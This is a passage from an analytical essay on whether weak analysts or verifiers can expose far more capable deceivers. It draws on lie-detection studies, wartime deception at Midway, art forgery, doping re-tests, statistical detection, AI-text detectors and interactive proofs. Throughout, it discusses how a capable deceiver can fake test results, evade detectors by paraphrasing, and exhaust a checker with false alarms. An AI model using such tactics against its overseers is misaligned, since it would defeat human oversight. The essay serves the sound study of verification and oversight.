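A reader pointed out in a comment under the blog post that these rates are much less impressive when liars are rare. If 100 in every 1,000 people were lying, the drawing test would flag 75 of the liars along with 180 of the 900 honest people, so about seven in ten of the people flagged would be telling the truth.

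### How much unexpected questions help

Without special techniques, people are poor at detecting lies. *The Effect of Question Expectedness and Experience on Lying about Intentions* (2012) gives average accuracy rates of 54 per cent for laypeople and 56 per cent for professionals, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A "cognitive approach" tries to exploit the mental effort of lying through three techniques: asking unexpected questions, adding to that effort directly, and encouraging people to say more.

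*A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) combined many experiments and found that this approach was 71 per cent accurate, against 56 per cent for standard interviews. *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection* (Levine and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the data and concluded that the advantage was "much smaller than previously claimed". The original analysis had mixed people's judgements with statistical classifications, in which researchers measure features of the answers and calculate how well those features separate liars from truth-tellers. When Levine's group separated the two kinds of result, the statistical methods were right 78 per cent of the time and people 62 per cent.

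In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) tested whether interviewers could tell who was lying. They sent 60 students across a university campus to fetch some boxes. Another 60 stayed behind and had five minutes to prepare a lie about having done it. Ten doctoral students, who didn't know who was lying, then interviewed them one at a time. Every interview began with five general questions. The other five were more general questions, unexpected questions about how the student had planned the errand, or unexpected questions about places and times.

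| Type of question | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Liars judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| Unexpected, about planning | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Unexpected, about places and times | 75% | 55% | 65% |

The 65 per cent represents 26 correct judgements out of 40, and Parkhouse and Ormerod could not rule out chance. A larger experiment might have shown a real benefit. In their second experiment, people who read the transcripts did judge more accurately when the questions were unexpected.

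*Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung by a Bee?* (Liu, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) reports a similarly disappointing result with children. Lying and truthful children differed in how willing they were to answer unexpected questions, but adults who watched them answer these questions were no better at spotting the liars than adults who watched them answer expected ones. Overall, the adults were right 57 per cent of the time.

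Vrij and colleagues' experiment with pairs tested something rather different from Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment with single students. An analyst questioning a pair can compare their drawings of a restaurant and see whether they put the door in the same place, but with a single student she has to judge from how he answers.

### Liars who feel no strain

Most of this research relies on the mental effort of lying. An unexpected question is supposed to add to a liar's burden, while an honest person simply remembers the answer. Even among students, this was only partly true in Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment. Liars rated the interviews much harder than truth-tellers did (4.5 out of 7 against 2.3), but unexpected questions made the interview harder for both groups by about the same amount.

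A deceiver with plenty of memory and time may feel no strain. *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (Leins and colleagues, 2012) followed up a finding that liars are less consistent than truth-tellers when they draw a scene in one account and describe it in words in another. The suspected cause, as the title indicates, is that liars find it hard to switch between the two. A deceiver who had stored a floor plan could produce both the drawing and the description from it, and they would agree.

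His answers might even be too complete, since people who really had lunch forget where the nearest diners sat. But he could fake some forgetting, just as he would plant mistakes in other evidence. An analyst who had learned from human liars to distrust hesitation and thin detail would find him unusually convincing. Results on individual human liars are therefore very weak evidence about such a deceiver.

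Comparing separate accounts depends less on the speakers being under strain, since two people who can't confer may contradict each other even when they are relaxed. But if one mind controls both speakers, keeping them apart doesn't really separate them.

Even a deceiver who relies on other people can prepare them for questions he hasn't foreseen. He could send both liars to the restaurant for a real lunch a week earlier and tell them to change only the date. They could then answer almost any question about doors, tables and waiters from memory, and their drawings would match. The analyst would have to ask about something that differed between the two days, such as the weather or the soup. CREST's *Interview Tactics*, a guide for professional interviewers, mentions a study in which liars gave more detail than truth-tellers about outcomes but less about the process. The analyst could therefore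 also ask how the liars arranged the lunch, which they may have neglected to prepare, but a deceiver who has read the guide can rehearse them on that too.

### The water signal before Midway

The message about Midway's water shortage in May 1942 was a planned experiment of the kind that Jones recommended.

American codebreakers knew that the Japanese navy was preparing to attack a place it called AF. They had good reason to think AF was Midway, and had first made the connection on 13 March. But some officers in Washington disagreed and suggested Samoa, the west coast of the United States and even Hawaii, as Frederick Parker, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), recounts in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*. According to the NSA's *Water Shortage* (2021), the disagreement mattered because Admiral Chester Nimitz could not commit his limited forces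 on a hunch.

Joseph Rochefort, who ran the codebreaking unit in Hawaii, asked his colleague Jasper Holmes how they might confirm the identification. Holmes knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii. He also knew that an undersea cable still connected Hawaii to Midway, so they could send an order there that the Japanese wouldn't hear. He proposed telling Midway's commander to report in an uncoded radio message that the island's freshwater plant had broken down. Another codebreaker predicted that the Japanese on Wake Island would pick up the message and pass it on to Tokyo.

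On 22 May the American listening station in Melbourne circulated a decoded Japanese report that the air unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks. The staff there apparently didn't know about the trick, because they added a note saying they had asked Hawaii to check whether the water message was authentic.

Parker had searched the fleet's message files for the order to Midway, found nothing, and written that no direct evidence of the episode existed. Donald Showers, who as a young ensign had sat at the desk next to Holmes, then wrote to Parker that he had watched the whole conversation. The evidence is now fairly good, though part of it depends on one man's memory of events decades earlier.

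To use invented figures, the chance of intercepting a report about water at AF might have been 50 per cent if AF was Midway and 1 in 1,000 if it was somewhere else. Intercepting the report would then multiply the odds that AF was Midway by 500. The Japanese supplied this evidence themselves, and had no chance to prepare it because they didn't know they were being tested.

A more capable opponent might have recognized the water message as a trick. Stech and Elsässer list it among the clues that could have alerted the Japanese to American deception. A garrison expecting trouble would be unlikely to announce its weakness in plain language. If the Japanese had suspected that the Americans were reading their code, they could have falsely reported a water shortage under a different code name. Washington would then have had strong evidence for the wrong island.

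The analyst can protect herself by choosing an experiment whose result the deceiver couldn't fake even if he recognised the test. The Japanese feint that Stech and Elsässer proposed is one example. A photograph of a hostage holding today's newspaper offers weaker protection, because it proves the picture is recent only if the kidnapper can't paste a new front page into an old photograph. As the capability gap grows, the deceiver can fake the results of more experiments, and the analyst has to rely on those that require real ships or real petrol.

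### Vermeers with young lead

A deceiver cannot prepare in the ordinary way for a check that nobody has invented yet. In 1937 a museum in Rotterdam acquired *The Supper at Emmaus* for more than half a million guilders as a lost work by the seventeenth-century painter Johannes Vermeer, but the Dutch artist Han van Meegeren had just painted it.

Van Meegeren knew which checks to expect. He used a seventeenth-century canvas and ground his pigments by hand. Experts often rubbed a painting with alcohol, which softens oil paint that hasn't had many decades to harden, so he mixed a synthetic resin into his paint and baked the picture. The picture passed inspection, even though the resin didn't exist before the twentieth century and any chemist who looked for it in 1937 could have found it. Chemists looked only after the war, when the Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a Vermeer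 to Hermann Göring and he confessed to forgery to avoid being treated as a collaborator who had sold a national treasure.

Some critics still insisted that *Emmaus* was genuine. In 1968, about twenty years after van Meegeren's death, the American chemist Bernard Keisch published a test of the lead in its white paint. Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through radium into lead-210, a radioactive form of lead. Smelting removes most of the radium but leaves the lead-210. Half of the lead-210 then decays every 22 years, with little radium left to replace it. In paint three hundred years old, almost all of the original lead-210 has gone, and what remains should decay at about the same rate as the radium.

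In each gram of lead from *Emmaus*, Keisch found about 8.5 decays a minute from lead-210 and 0.8 from radium. If the paint had been three hundred years old, the excess of 7.7 would have halved nearly fourteen times, from about 98,000 decays a minute. That starting level would require an extraordinarily radioactive ore, so the lead was modern.

Van Meegeren could hardly have foreseen this test, but a much better scientist might have. Physicists in 1937 already knew the chain of decays and roughly how long each step took. Anyone who thought of applying this knowledge to paint would also have seen that he could pass the test by making the white pigment from the lead of an old church roof. Lead smelted in Vermeer's time would have lost its excess lead-210 by 1937, and the forgery would have passed Keisch's test. So a check that doesn't exist yet can still be predictable if it relies only on known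 facts. The analyst is safer with a check that depends on a discovery nobody has made. A more capable deceiver may make that discovery before she does, though reasoning alone won't give him measurements that no one has taken.

A forger can also protect himself without knowing what the future test will be. Old lead would pass any test of the lead's age because it really is old. Each genuine ingredient removes a group of possible checks, but he can't obtain paint that Vermeer himself put on the canvas.

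### Samples in the freezer

Olympic officials store athletes' urine and blood for years so that laboratories can re-examine them with better tests. Testing at the time of the 2012 London Games caught nine athletes. The International Testing Agency, which completed the re-examination of the stored samples, reported 73 further violations and the loss of 31 medals.

Many of these cases involved old-fashioned steroids. The athletes had stopped taking them early enough that the tests of 2012 couldn't detect the drugs in their urine. Chemists then learned to detect breakdown products that last for weeks. The stored samples worked as a commitment, because an athlete who read about the new method in 2015 couldn't change what was in the bottle.

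An athlete could still pass later tests if somebody replaced his stored urine. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, helped develop an improved test for one steroid while also helping Russian athletes to dope. At the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, he and his colleagues passed bottles of urine through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and replaced the contents with clean urine that the athletes had provided months earlier. No future steroid test could find anything in the clean urine, so Rodchenkov didn't have to predict what the tests would be.

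He exposed the scheme himself after fleeing to the United States, much as Aspillaga had exposed Cuba's double agents. Investigators then examined the bottles and found scratches inside some of the caps. Some samples also contained more salt than a healthy person's urine could. The Russians had added salt to make the clean urine match the measurements on the original paperwork, and this created another inconsistency.

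A late discovery is most useful when the analyst can still undo some of the damage. Officials could give the London medals to other athletes, but they couldn't give them the moment on the podium or the sponsorship that would have followed. If a deceiver needs his cover to last only until invading troops have landed, or until he controls the freezer that holds the samples, the prospect of a better test in eight years won't deter him.

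The result can still help an analyst with her next case. If 73 athletes escaped detection in London and nine did not, the tests at the time caught at most about 11 per cent of those who doped. The stored samples gave later officials a much better idea of how little a negative test had meant. An official who knew only about the nine might have thought the tests were working well and few athletes were cheating.

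## Would a weaker analyst find the flaws that remain?

A deceiver who removes every large flaw from a cover may still leave small ones. Suppose lorries reach a real airfield at eight o'clock on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the times vary) of twenty minutes, while lorries reach the dummy two minutes later on average. An agent at the gate would never notice, because ordinary delays are much longer than two minutes, but an analyst who records enough arrivals can find the difference.

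### Counting lorries

Let *e* be the error divided by the standard deviation, here 2/20 or 0.1. The analyst averages *n* lorry arrival times and raises the alarm if the average is too late. The standard deviation of an average of *n* independent times is 1/√n that of a single time, so the two-minute error becomes easier to detect as *n* grows.

She wants to suspect no more than 5 per cent of real airfields and to catch 95 per cent of dummies. To get the first, she must set her cut-off 1.645 standard deviations of the average above the real airfield's mean. To get the second, the dummy's mean must lie another 1.645 above the cut-off. So e√n has to reach 3.29, which gives

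n = (3.29/e)² ≈ 10.8/e²

For an error of 0.1, the analyst needs about 1,080 lorries, or three and a half months at ten a day. If the deceiver cuts the error to twelve seconds, *e* falls to 0.01 and the analyst needs about 108,000 lorries, which would take nearly thirty years. A cover ten times as accurate requires a hundred times as much evidence to expose. Many deceptions end long before that. In the six weeks that German forces waited near Calais, an analyst counting ten lorries a day would have counted 420, enough to detect an error of about three minutes but not a smaller one.

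Not knowing where to look adds comparatively little to the number of observations she needs. If she tests a thousand different measurements and still wants only a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm, she has to set a stricter cut-off for each. She then needs about 31/e² observations, less than three times as many as for a single measurement. But the flaw has to show up in one of the measurements she tests, and some patterns might be visible only to someone with far more computing power.

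The formula also assumes that the observations are independent. If roadworks delay every lorry for a week, she learns little more from seventy late arrivals than from one.

### Text written by machines

Researchers have argued over the same calculation in trying to detect text written by AI. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any detector can do. They measured performance by the chance that the detector gives a random machine-written passage a more suspicious score than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They showed that the score can't exceed

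1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between how likely machines and people are to produce a passage from any given set. It is 0 if machines and people write identically and 1 if their writing never overlaps. When TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.875, and when TV is 0.1, the limit is about 0.6, so even the best detector approaches chance as machines write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that paraphrasing the text with a second program defeated many of the detectors then in use.

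Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this limit applies to one passage at a time. With enough independent passages from the same source, a detector can become as accurate as anyone likes, unless machine and human text have exactly the same distribution. If a phrase appears in 55 per cent of machine-written passages and 45 per cent of human ones, a detector that relies on it to judge a single passage is right 55 per cent of the time. Given 1,000 independent passages from one source, the detector can call the source a machine if the phrase appears in more than 500, and it will be wrong less than once in a thousand attempts.

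Both results are correct, but they apply to analysts with different amounts of evidence. Someone investigating an account with a thousand posts may have enough, but a teacher with one essay doesn't. The teacher can't fix this by counting each sentence as separate evidence, because sentences by one author on one subject are far from independent.

Later experiments offer some support to each side. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited people who often use chatbots for writing. A majority vote of five of them misjudged only one of 300 articles, even though some of the machine-written ones had been paraphrased to disguise them. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, published the same year, Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite text, using a detector's scores to choose the wordings that looked most human. This greatly reduced detection, even by detectors they hadn't used for the rewriting.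 The human judges read text from 2024 models, so their score is weak evidence of how well people could detect text from 2026 models. The mathematics doesn't settle this, because it gives the amount of evidence needed to detect a difference of a given size, but not how large the difference between human and machine text is.

### Knowing the genuine article

So far the analyst has known exactly when lorries reach a real airfield. In practice she has to estimate this from airfields she is sure are real, which limits how small an error she can detect. If she has timed 500 genuine lorries, her estimate of the average arrival time is still uncertain. By the same standard of 5 and 95 per cent, she can't detect an error below about 0.15, or three minutes, however long she watches the suspect field.

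Real airfields also differ from one another, because some are further from the depot. If their averages vary with a standard deviation of five minutes, a dummy that is two minutes late is well within the normal range. Even if she measures its average perfectly, a test that flags 5 per cent of real airfields will catch only about 11 per cent of such dummies. She would do better with a record of this airfield from before the suspected deception began.

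Users of AI detectors have made this mistake. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for a test of English as a foreign language, and on average the detectors classified more than half as machine-written. The detectors had measured a real difference between two groups of human writers, since the essays used a narrower vocabulary and more predictable phrasing than the human writing the detectors treated as normal.

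Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, describes how an American air force group worked out the real purpose of two Soviet sites in the early 1980s by comparing ten years of satellite pictures and looking for changes and oddities. The sites, at Chekov and Sharapovo outside Moscow, were deep underground command posts built to shelter the leadership in a nuclear war. The Soviet Union had disguised them as research facilities.

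### Warnings in every case

Real analysts have usually missed deceptions with much larger flaws than those an ideal analyst could detect by recording every lorry. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) collected cases of surprise and deception in war from 1914 to 1968. Heuer reports the results for 68 of them. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where it was tried, although no operation had perfect security and the victim always received some more or less specific warning.

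In 79 per cent of the cases the deceiver exploited something the victim already believed. Heuer thinks this explains much of the deceivers' success, because people notice what they expect and find reasons to dismiss the rest. In an extreme example he gives from Double-Cross, the British tried to expose one of their own double agents, hoping that the Germans would trust the others more. They had him behave more and more blatantly, but the Germans refused to believe he had changed sides.

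Experiments have found several habits that would hinder such an analyst. In one, researchers gave experts a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, but left out some branches. The experts didn't notice how much was missing. An analyst may likewise overlook a clue when it is the absence of something, such as an engine she should have heard. In another experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters gave them scores unrelated to their performance. They went on believing they had done well or badly even after the experimenters admitted that the scores were made up. So an analyst may keep an impression she got from an agent even after she learns that the enemy controls him.

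Heuer also reports that extra information generally makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate. They fit each new item into the explanation they already have. This weakens Jones's advice to open more channels, since a channel improves the evidence but doesn't change how the analyst reads it. The lorry calculation has the same weakness, because it assumes she adds up all 1,080 arrivals. If she considers them one at a time and excuses each one, she'll never find the two minutes.

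A source's record of telling the truth can also mislead analysts. Before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet Union announced military exercises as cover for moving its troops. *Practice to Deceive* (Davis and Grabo, 1972), a talk by two American warning specialists, says that many analysts accepted the announcements because every earlier one had been true. Some still described the exercises as real after the invasion, using details from the Soviet press. Davis and Grabo considered the deception elementary. The Soviet Union presumably hadn't planned its years of truthful announcements as preparation for it.

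### Which deceptions get counted

Whaley's figure of 91 per cent depends on which deceptions he could find. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, he says that only six of his cases reached him labelled as deception. About halfway through the research, he began looking closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise, and he searched for confirmation if he found any.

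This is a sensible way to find deceptions, but a risky way to measure how often they work. A trick that fools nobody may produce no surprise, and then nobody following the rule would look for it. The bias also affects Whaley's wider claims. At the seminar where Davis and Grabo spoke, he reported on 168 battles and said that deception was a main cause or significant factor in 82 per cent of strategic surprises. He would probably have found some deception in the unsurprising battles too if he had looked as hard. He also treated very uneven casualties as a clue to surprise or deception, which makes it hard to interpret his finding that casualties favoured the attacker by 15 to 1 with surprise and 1.7 to 1 without it.

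Unrecorded cases could have a large effect on the success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that historians know of 100 deceptions, 91 of them successful. If another 60 failed without being recorded and 30 succeeded without ever being discovered, the true success rate would be 121 out of 190, or 64 per cent.

Whaley's evidence that warnings are always present is better than this suggests. A surprise attack becomes known when the troops arrive, so historians can search the victim's files for warnings even if no analyst saw through the cover. Unlike his later comparison of detectives, his sample therefore includes deceptions that fooled every analyst at the time. If able deceivers often left no trace, some of these attacks should have come without warning.

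But this applies only to deceptions that end in an attack. A state may never have to use a command post it has hidden, and a state that exaggerates its strength hopes never to have to prove it. Without the satellite comparison, Chekov and Sharapovo might still be recorded as research facilities. A more capable deceiver could also prefer aims that never require it to reveal itself, and we can't tell from Whaley's cases how often such a cover would contain warnings.

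A "more or less specific" warning is also easier to recognise after the attack. An intelligence service receives rumours of attack on many days when nobody attacks, and it would have to count those days too to know how reliable such rumours are. Heuer makes the same objection to Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, which found that the victims had discounted reports of preparations each time. Ben-Zvi recommended giving such reports more weight, but he didn't study the occasions when analysts had rightly dismissed them.

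### Ten captured plans

Whaley studied ten occasions when one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an intended attack. Five of the plans were fakes meant to be found, and the other five were real and had leaked. According to Heuer, the recipients believed all five fakes and rejected four of the five real plans.

That is one right answer in ten, and someone tossing a coin would do that badly only about once in a hundred tries. Ten cases are too few for an exact rate, and history books are more likely to include a general who ignored the enemy's real plan than one who believed it. But there is a good reason to expect analysts to do worse than chance here. A deceiver writes a fake plan to match what the reader expects, while the author of a real plan of attack often picks a target the reader doesn't expect, to gain surprise. An analyst who judges a plan by whether it seems plausible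 will therefore tend to get both kinds wrong.

She can't solve the problem by reversing her judgement. If a deceiver learned that she now believed implausible plans, he could forge one. He could also leak his real plan in suspicious circumstances and rely on her to reject it. Stech and Elsässer list this tactic as "double play".

### The evidence before Midway

Stech and Elsässer's reconstruction of the evidence before the battle of Midway shows how a particular set of warnings looked to the people who received them, which Whaley's figures don't. They list 18 items and mark each as supporting or opposing three hypotheses: the attack would surprise the Americans, whose carriers would then come to Midway's aid (the Japanese plan); it would surprise them, but their carriers would stay away; or their carriers would be waiting.

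They count the items twice, first by asking how likely each idea is given an item, and then by asking how likely the item would be if the idea were true and if it were false. The likelihood ratio compares those last two probabilities.

| What the Americans would do | First count: for / against / unclear | Second count: for / against / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Be surprised, then respond | 9 / 9 / 0 | 8 / 9 / 1 |
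| Be surprised and stay away | 7 / 6 / 5 | 9 / 8 / 1 |
| Lie in wait | 10 / 7 / 1 | 9 / 7 / 2 |

The counts barely differ between the three ideas, and counting gives a stale rumour as much weight as a sighting of enemy ships. A Japanese planner who looked at the counts would have had good reason to doubt his plan, which treated the first idea as settled, but little reason to choose the third.

The probability model, which gives the items different weights, points much more clearly to an ambush. Its estimated probability of one reached 98 per cent by the end, after rising from 10 to 70 per cent in May. That month, every long-range reconnaissance flight to Midway was lost, and there were reports that American patrols were flying further and that urgent radio traffic around Hawaii had increased sharply.

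Hindsight affects the choice of items as well as their weights. The 18 items include a Japanese scout's report of American carriers within 150 miles, which came at 8.20 a.m. on 4 June, after the battle had begun. Two more date from 3 June. Without these three, the first count becomes 8 for and 7 against for the Japanese plan, and 8 for and 6 against for the ambush, so the counting method would have been about as unhelpful a few days earlier. The selection of the other items is harder to correct, because Stech and Elsässer knew that the patrols mattered, while the Japanese had to pick them out from everything else that reached them that spring. The model's 70 per cent for late May is therefore likely to be too high for an analyst working at the time, though nobody can say by how much.

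Some Japanese officers considered the right answer. During war games in early May, a participant raised the possibility that American carriers might appear on the fleet's flank, but the umpire kept it from affecting the plans. An analyst may also find the flaw in time but fail to tell the person who needs to know. On 2 June the naval staff estimated that the Americans had discovered the operation and might be sending carriers to ambush the fleet. Its urgent message didn't reach the Japanese carriers, whose own estimate the next day was that no powerful American force was nearby.

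### When most alarms are false

An analyst who takes every oddity seriously can end up suspecting mostly honest cases when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are deceptive, and a good check flags 90 per cent of the deceptive cases and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 90 deceptive cases and 495 honest ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged cases are deceptive.

The same check is much more useful where deception is common. If three cases in ten were deceptive, as they might be among captured plans in wartime, about 89 per cent of flagged cases would be deceptive. An analyst who moves between the two settings will badly misjudge flagged cases if she trusts the check as much as she did before.

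Fifteen per cent is still enough to justify another look. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would flag 81 of the 90 deceptive cases and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, raising the proportion of flagged cases that are deceptive to about 76 per cent. It would help much less if the same innocent cause set off both checks, as when a squadron short of fuel has both silent engines and idle lorries.

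Telling analysts to be more suspicious doesn't make the check any better. It makes them flag more of everything.

| | Deceptive cases flagged (of 100) | Honest cases flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flagged cases that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| The same check with a more suspicious analyst | 98 | 1,980 | 5% |
| The original check against abler deceivers | 6 | 495 | 1.2% |

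Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy, thought that an analyst who is more alert to deception may, paradoxically, become easier to deceive. Heuer explains that this could happen because a suspicious analyst trusts all her evidence less, so she relies more on what she already believed. If she then decides that some of the evidence is a plant, she'll probably pick the part that doesn't fit her beliefs. But a deceiver who is exploiting those beliefs has made his false evidence fit them, so she discards the true evidence.

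The paradox doesn't hold for every analyst. Heuer allows that an analyst who has never considered deception may benefit from doing so, because it can lead her to evidence she overlooked. Being more alert does harm when she is no better at telling which evidence to doubt.

False suspicion does harm too. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was most likely cover for an attack. He came, and Egypt and Israel later made peace. Heuer suspects that such errors are common and that historians study them less than successful deceptions. False alarms can also discredit the next warning. According to Bruce, after Angleton had spent years suspecting Soviet plots everywhere, senior officers in the CIA's operations directorate became fiercely unsympathetic to claims of strategic deception.

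A deceiver can produce this reaction on purpose. Heuer describes provoking a warning office into announcing several attacks that don't happen, so that nobody listens to the next announcement. This can work even if the cover has flaws, as long as enough false alarms look genuine that the real one seems like another mistake.

### Who has the advantage?

Jones and Whaley thought the analyst had the advantage over the deceiver. *Cyber Counterdeception* cites two people who disagreed. Handel wrote that deception is persistently difficult to expose, and Scot Macdonald (2007), as *Cyber Counterdeception* summarises him, thinks deceivers generally gain as new technologies and channels appear. Heuer likewise concluded that the deceiver "clearly holds most of the cards" when he reinforces what the target already believes.

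Heuer's best evidence against Whaley is Whaley's own finding that deceivers win nine times out of ten, which doesn't suggest that they are at a disadvantage. The two views are compatible if the analysts in Whaley's cases had an advantage they didn't use. Davis and Grabo lend this some support. They said in 1972 that the average American intelligence analyst was "almost totally unprepared" for deception, and that the Pentagon library's catalogue had no entry under either Warning or Deception. Most of the analysts in Whaley's cases may have been equally untrained.

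Better methods might recover some of that advantage. Heuer recommended listing every plausible explanation before weighing the evidence, and setting up a staff to make the case for deception. A procedure like Stech and Elsässer's can at least make an analyst consider all 18 items together. None of these methods has been properly tested against deceivers who adapt, and Heuer expected only gradual gains.

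These gains matter less against a far more capable deceiver, whose cover has smaller flaws. Training helps an analyst recognise evidence whose likelihood ratio is far from 1. The original check in the table flags deceptive cases 18 times as often as honest ones, so a careless analyst who ignores it loses a lot of information. Against the more capable deceivers the ratio is 1.2, and even the most careful analyst would need many more independent observations to learn much from it. Jones and Whaley's claim is therefore strongest where flaws are large and analysts are careless.

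Greater ability would matter less in the most common kind of deception, because deceivers of ordinary ability already succeed at it. There isn't much room to improve on 91 per cent, even if the true figure is somewhat lower. Greater ability would matter more when the deceiver has to persuade the analyst of something she doesn't expect. Heuer thinks human deceivers find this hard, partly because they know their own story so well that they overestimate how clear it is to the target. He advises them to begin with strong evidence and follow it quickly with more, before she can explain the first piece away. A deceiver who modelled her accurately would make fewer of these mistakes, so her stubbornness would protect her less.

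A better deceiver than the Americans at Midway would have extended the patrols around the Aleutians as well as those around Midway. But he would have needed aircraft for the northern patrols, and he couldn't have cancelled the ones at Midway, because the American fleet had to find the Japanese carriers before they found it.

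## Can a weak checker hold a far stronger party to the truth?

An analyst who counts lorries has to find the flaw in a cover by herself. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study how a checker could instead make the other side prove its claims. They asked how much a checker with little computing power could learn by questioning a party that has unlimited computing power and that she has no reason to trust. They found that she can learn a great deal, as long as the claim is exact.

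They call the exchange an *interactive proof*, the strong party the *prover* and the weak one the *verifier*. Her method of questioning has to meet two conditions. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince her (completeness). If it is false, no prover can convince her except by unlikely luck (soundness). Soundness covers every possible prover, including one far cleverer than she is who knows her whole method, so even that prover can't reliably keep a cover for a false claim consistent under her questioning.

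### Two graphs and a hidden coin

A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Suppose the dots are four radio stations and the lines show which stations communicate directly. In one graph the stations form a chain, 1–2–3–4. In another, station 1 is joined to each of the other three, forming a star. Renaming the stations can't turn the chain into the star, because only the star has a station with three lines.

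Anyone can see this with four dots, but with hundreds it can be very hard to tell whether two graphs are the same apart from the names. Fifty dots allow about 3 × 10⁶⁴ renamings. Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs really are different. The verifier can test him like this:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows him the result.
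3. He tells her which graph she started from.
4. She repeats this with a new toss each time, and rejects his claim at the first wrong answer.

If the graphs are different, the scrambled graph matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited computing power will always find out which. Suppose instead that he is lying and both graphs are chains, one running 1–2–3–4 and the other 2–4–1–3. There are twelve possible chains through four named stations, and her scrambling produces each with probability 1/12, whichever graph she started from. He therefore learns nothing about the coin from the scrambled graph and can only guess. He survives one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

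A true claim guarantees twenty right answers, so getting them multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least a million. A verifier who first gave the claim one chance in a thousand would now put the odds at about 1,050 to 1 in its favour.

A deceiver can defeat a random audit of his records by correcting all of them, but this protocol leaves him nothing to correct. Under Whaley's rule, a false thing must differ from a real one somewhere, but the rule doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect the difference. In this protocol, the difference changes the result of a check that a weak verifier can make.

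In this protocol, the verifier has to keep her coin tosses secret, because a prover who could see them would pass every round. Theorists later showed that a verifier can replace any interactive proof with one in which she tosses her coins openly. The prover then sees each toss after she makes it, but still can't predict the next.

### What the larger theorems add

By 1990 computer scientists had proved that an efficient verifier can check, in this way, the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. The theorem is written IP = PSPACE because the questions with interactive proofs that such a verifier can follow (IP) are exactly those a computer can answer with that much memory (PSPACE). Whether the first player can force a win at Go, with a limit on the number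 of moves, is a PSPACE question, so a verifier who could never analyse the game could still check a prover's answer.

The method converts a claim into a form in which almost any random check exposes a lie, whereas an audit of 50 records would probably miss one bad record in a thousand. The prover has to restate his claim using polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree for at most 100 values of x. If he sends a wrong one and the verifier picks x at random from a billion values, the chance that it gives the right result is at most 1 in 10 million. Otherwise, he must defend a new false value in the next round, and so on until the claim is simple enough for her to calculate herself.

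A second theorem, MIP = NEXP, shows that a verifier can check claims whose full proof may be exponentially long if she can question two or more provers who cannot communicate. A question of 100 binary digits, for example, might need a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ lines. She asks one prover about several lines and a second prover about just one of them. The second prover doesn't know what else she asked, so he has to answer as if reading from a fixed text or risk contradicting the first.

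The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, and they may even be copies of one program. But if a message passes between them during the questioning, one can fit his answer to the other's. They then amount to a single prover, who can prove only PSPACE claims. (Most computer scientists believe that NEXP is the larger class, though nobody has proved it.)

### Numbers that only look random

Cryptography supplies a result that favours the deceiver. A pseudorandom generator is a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of digits. A generator is secure if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

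| p(test flags a generated string) − p(test flags a random string) |

is negligibly small. Cryptographers call the two kinds of string *computationally indistinguishable*.

Suppose the seed has 128 binary digits and the output has a million. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a truly random string is almost certain to be one it can't produce. An observer with unlimited computing power could therefore tell the generator's output from a random string, given a single example, by trying every seed. At a billion billion seeds a second, that would take about ten trillion years.

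The lorries at the dummy airfield were hard to catch because the error was small and the analyst needed more data. Here the difference is almost as large as possible and she has all the data she needs, but she can't do the calculation. The deceiver doesn't have to be more capable than she is. Even with every computer in the world, she can fail to detect a string he generated on an old laptop.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one, and much of modern cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind. Even if these assumptions hold, the result applies only to what the generator imitates. A deceiver can use a generator to scatter his lorries' arrival times, but if the average is two minutes late, the analyst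 can still find that by counting.

The two results don't conflict, because a different party has to do the work in each. Suppose a man hands the verifier a string and claims that no seed produces it. With only the string, she would have to find a seed herself to refute him, which she can't do. But she can make him prove his claim through an interactive proof, because it is an exact statement about a known procedure and well within PSPACE. If a seed does exist, no prover is likely to convince her that none does.

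But to give that proof, an honest prover would have to rule out every seed, which would take more computing power than any real person or machine has. A verifier who rejected every claim without a proof would therefore reject some honest people along with the liars.

### Replacing the missing proof with an opponent

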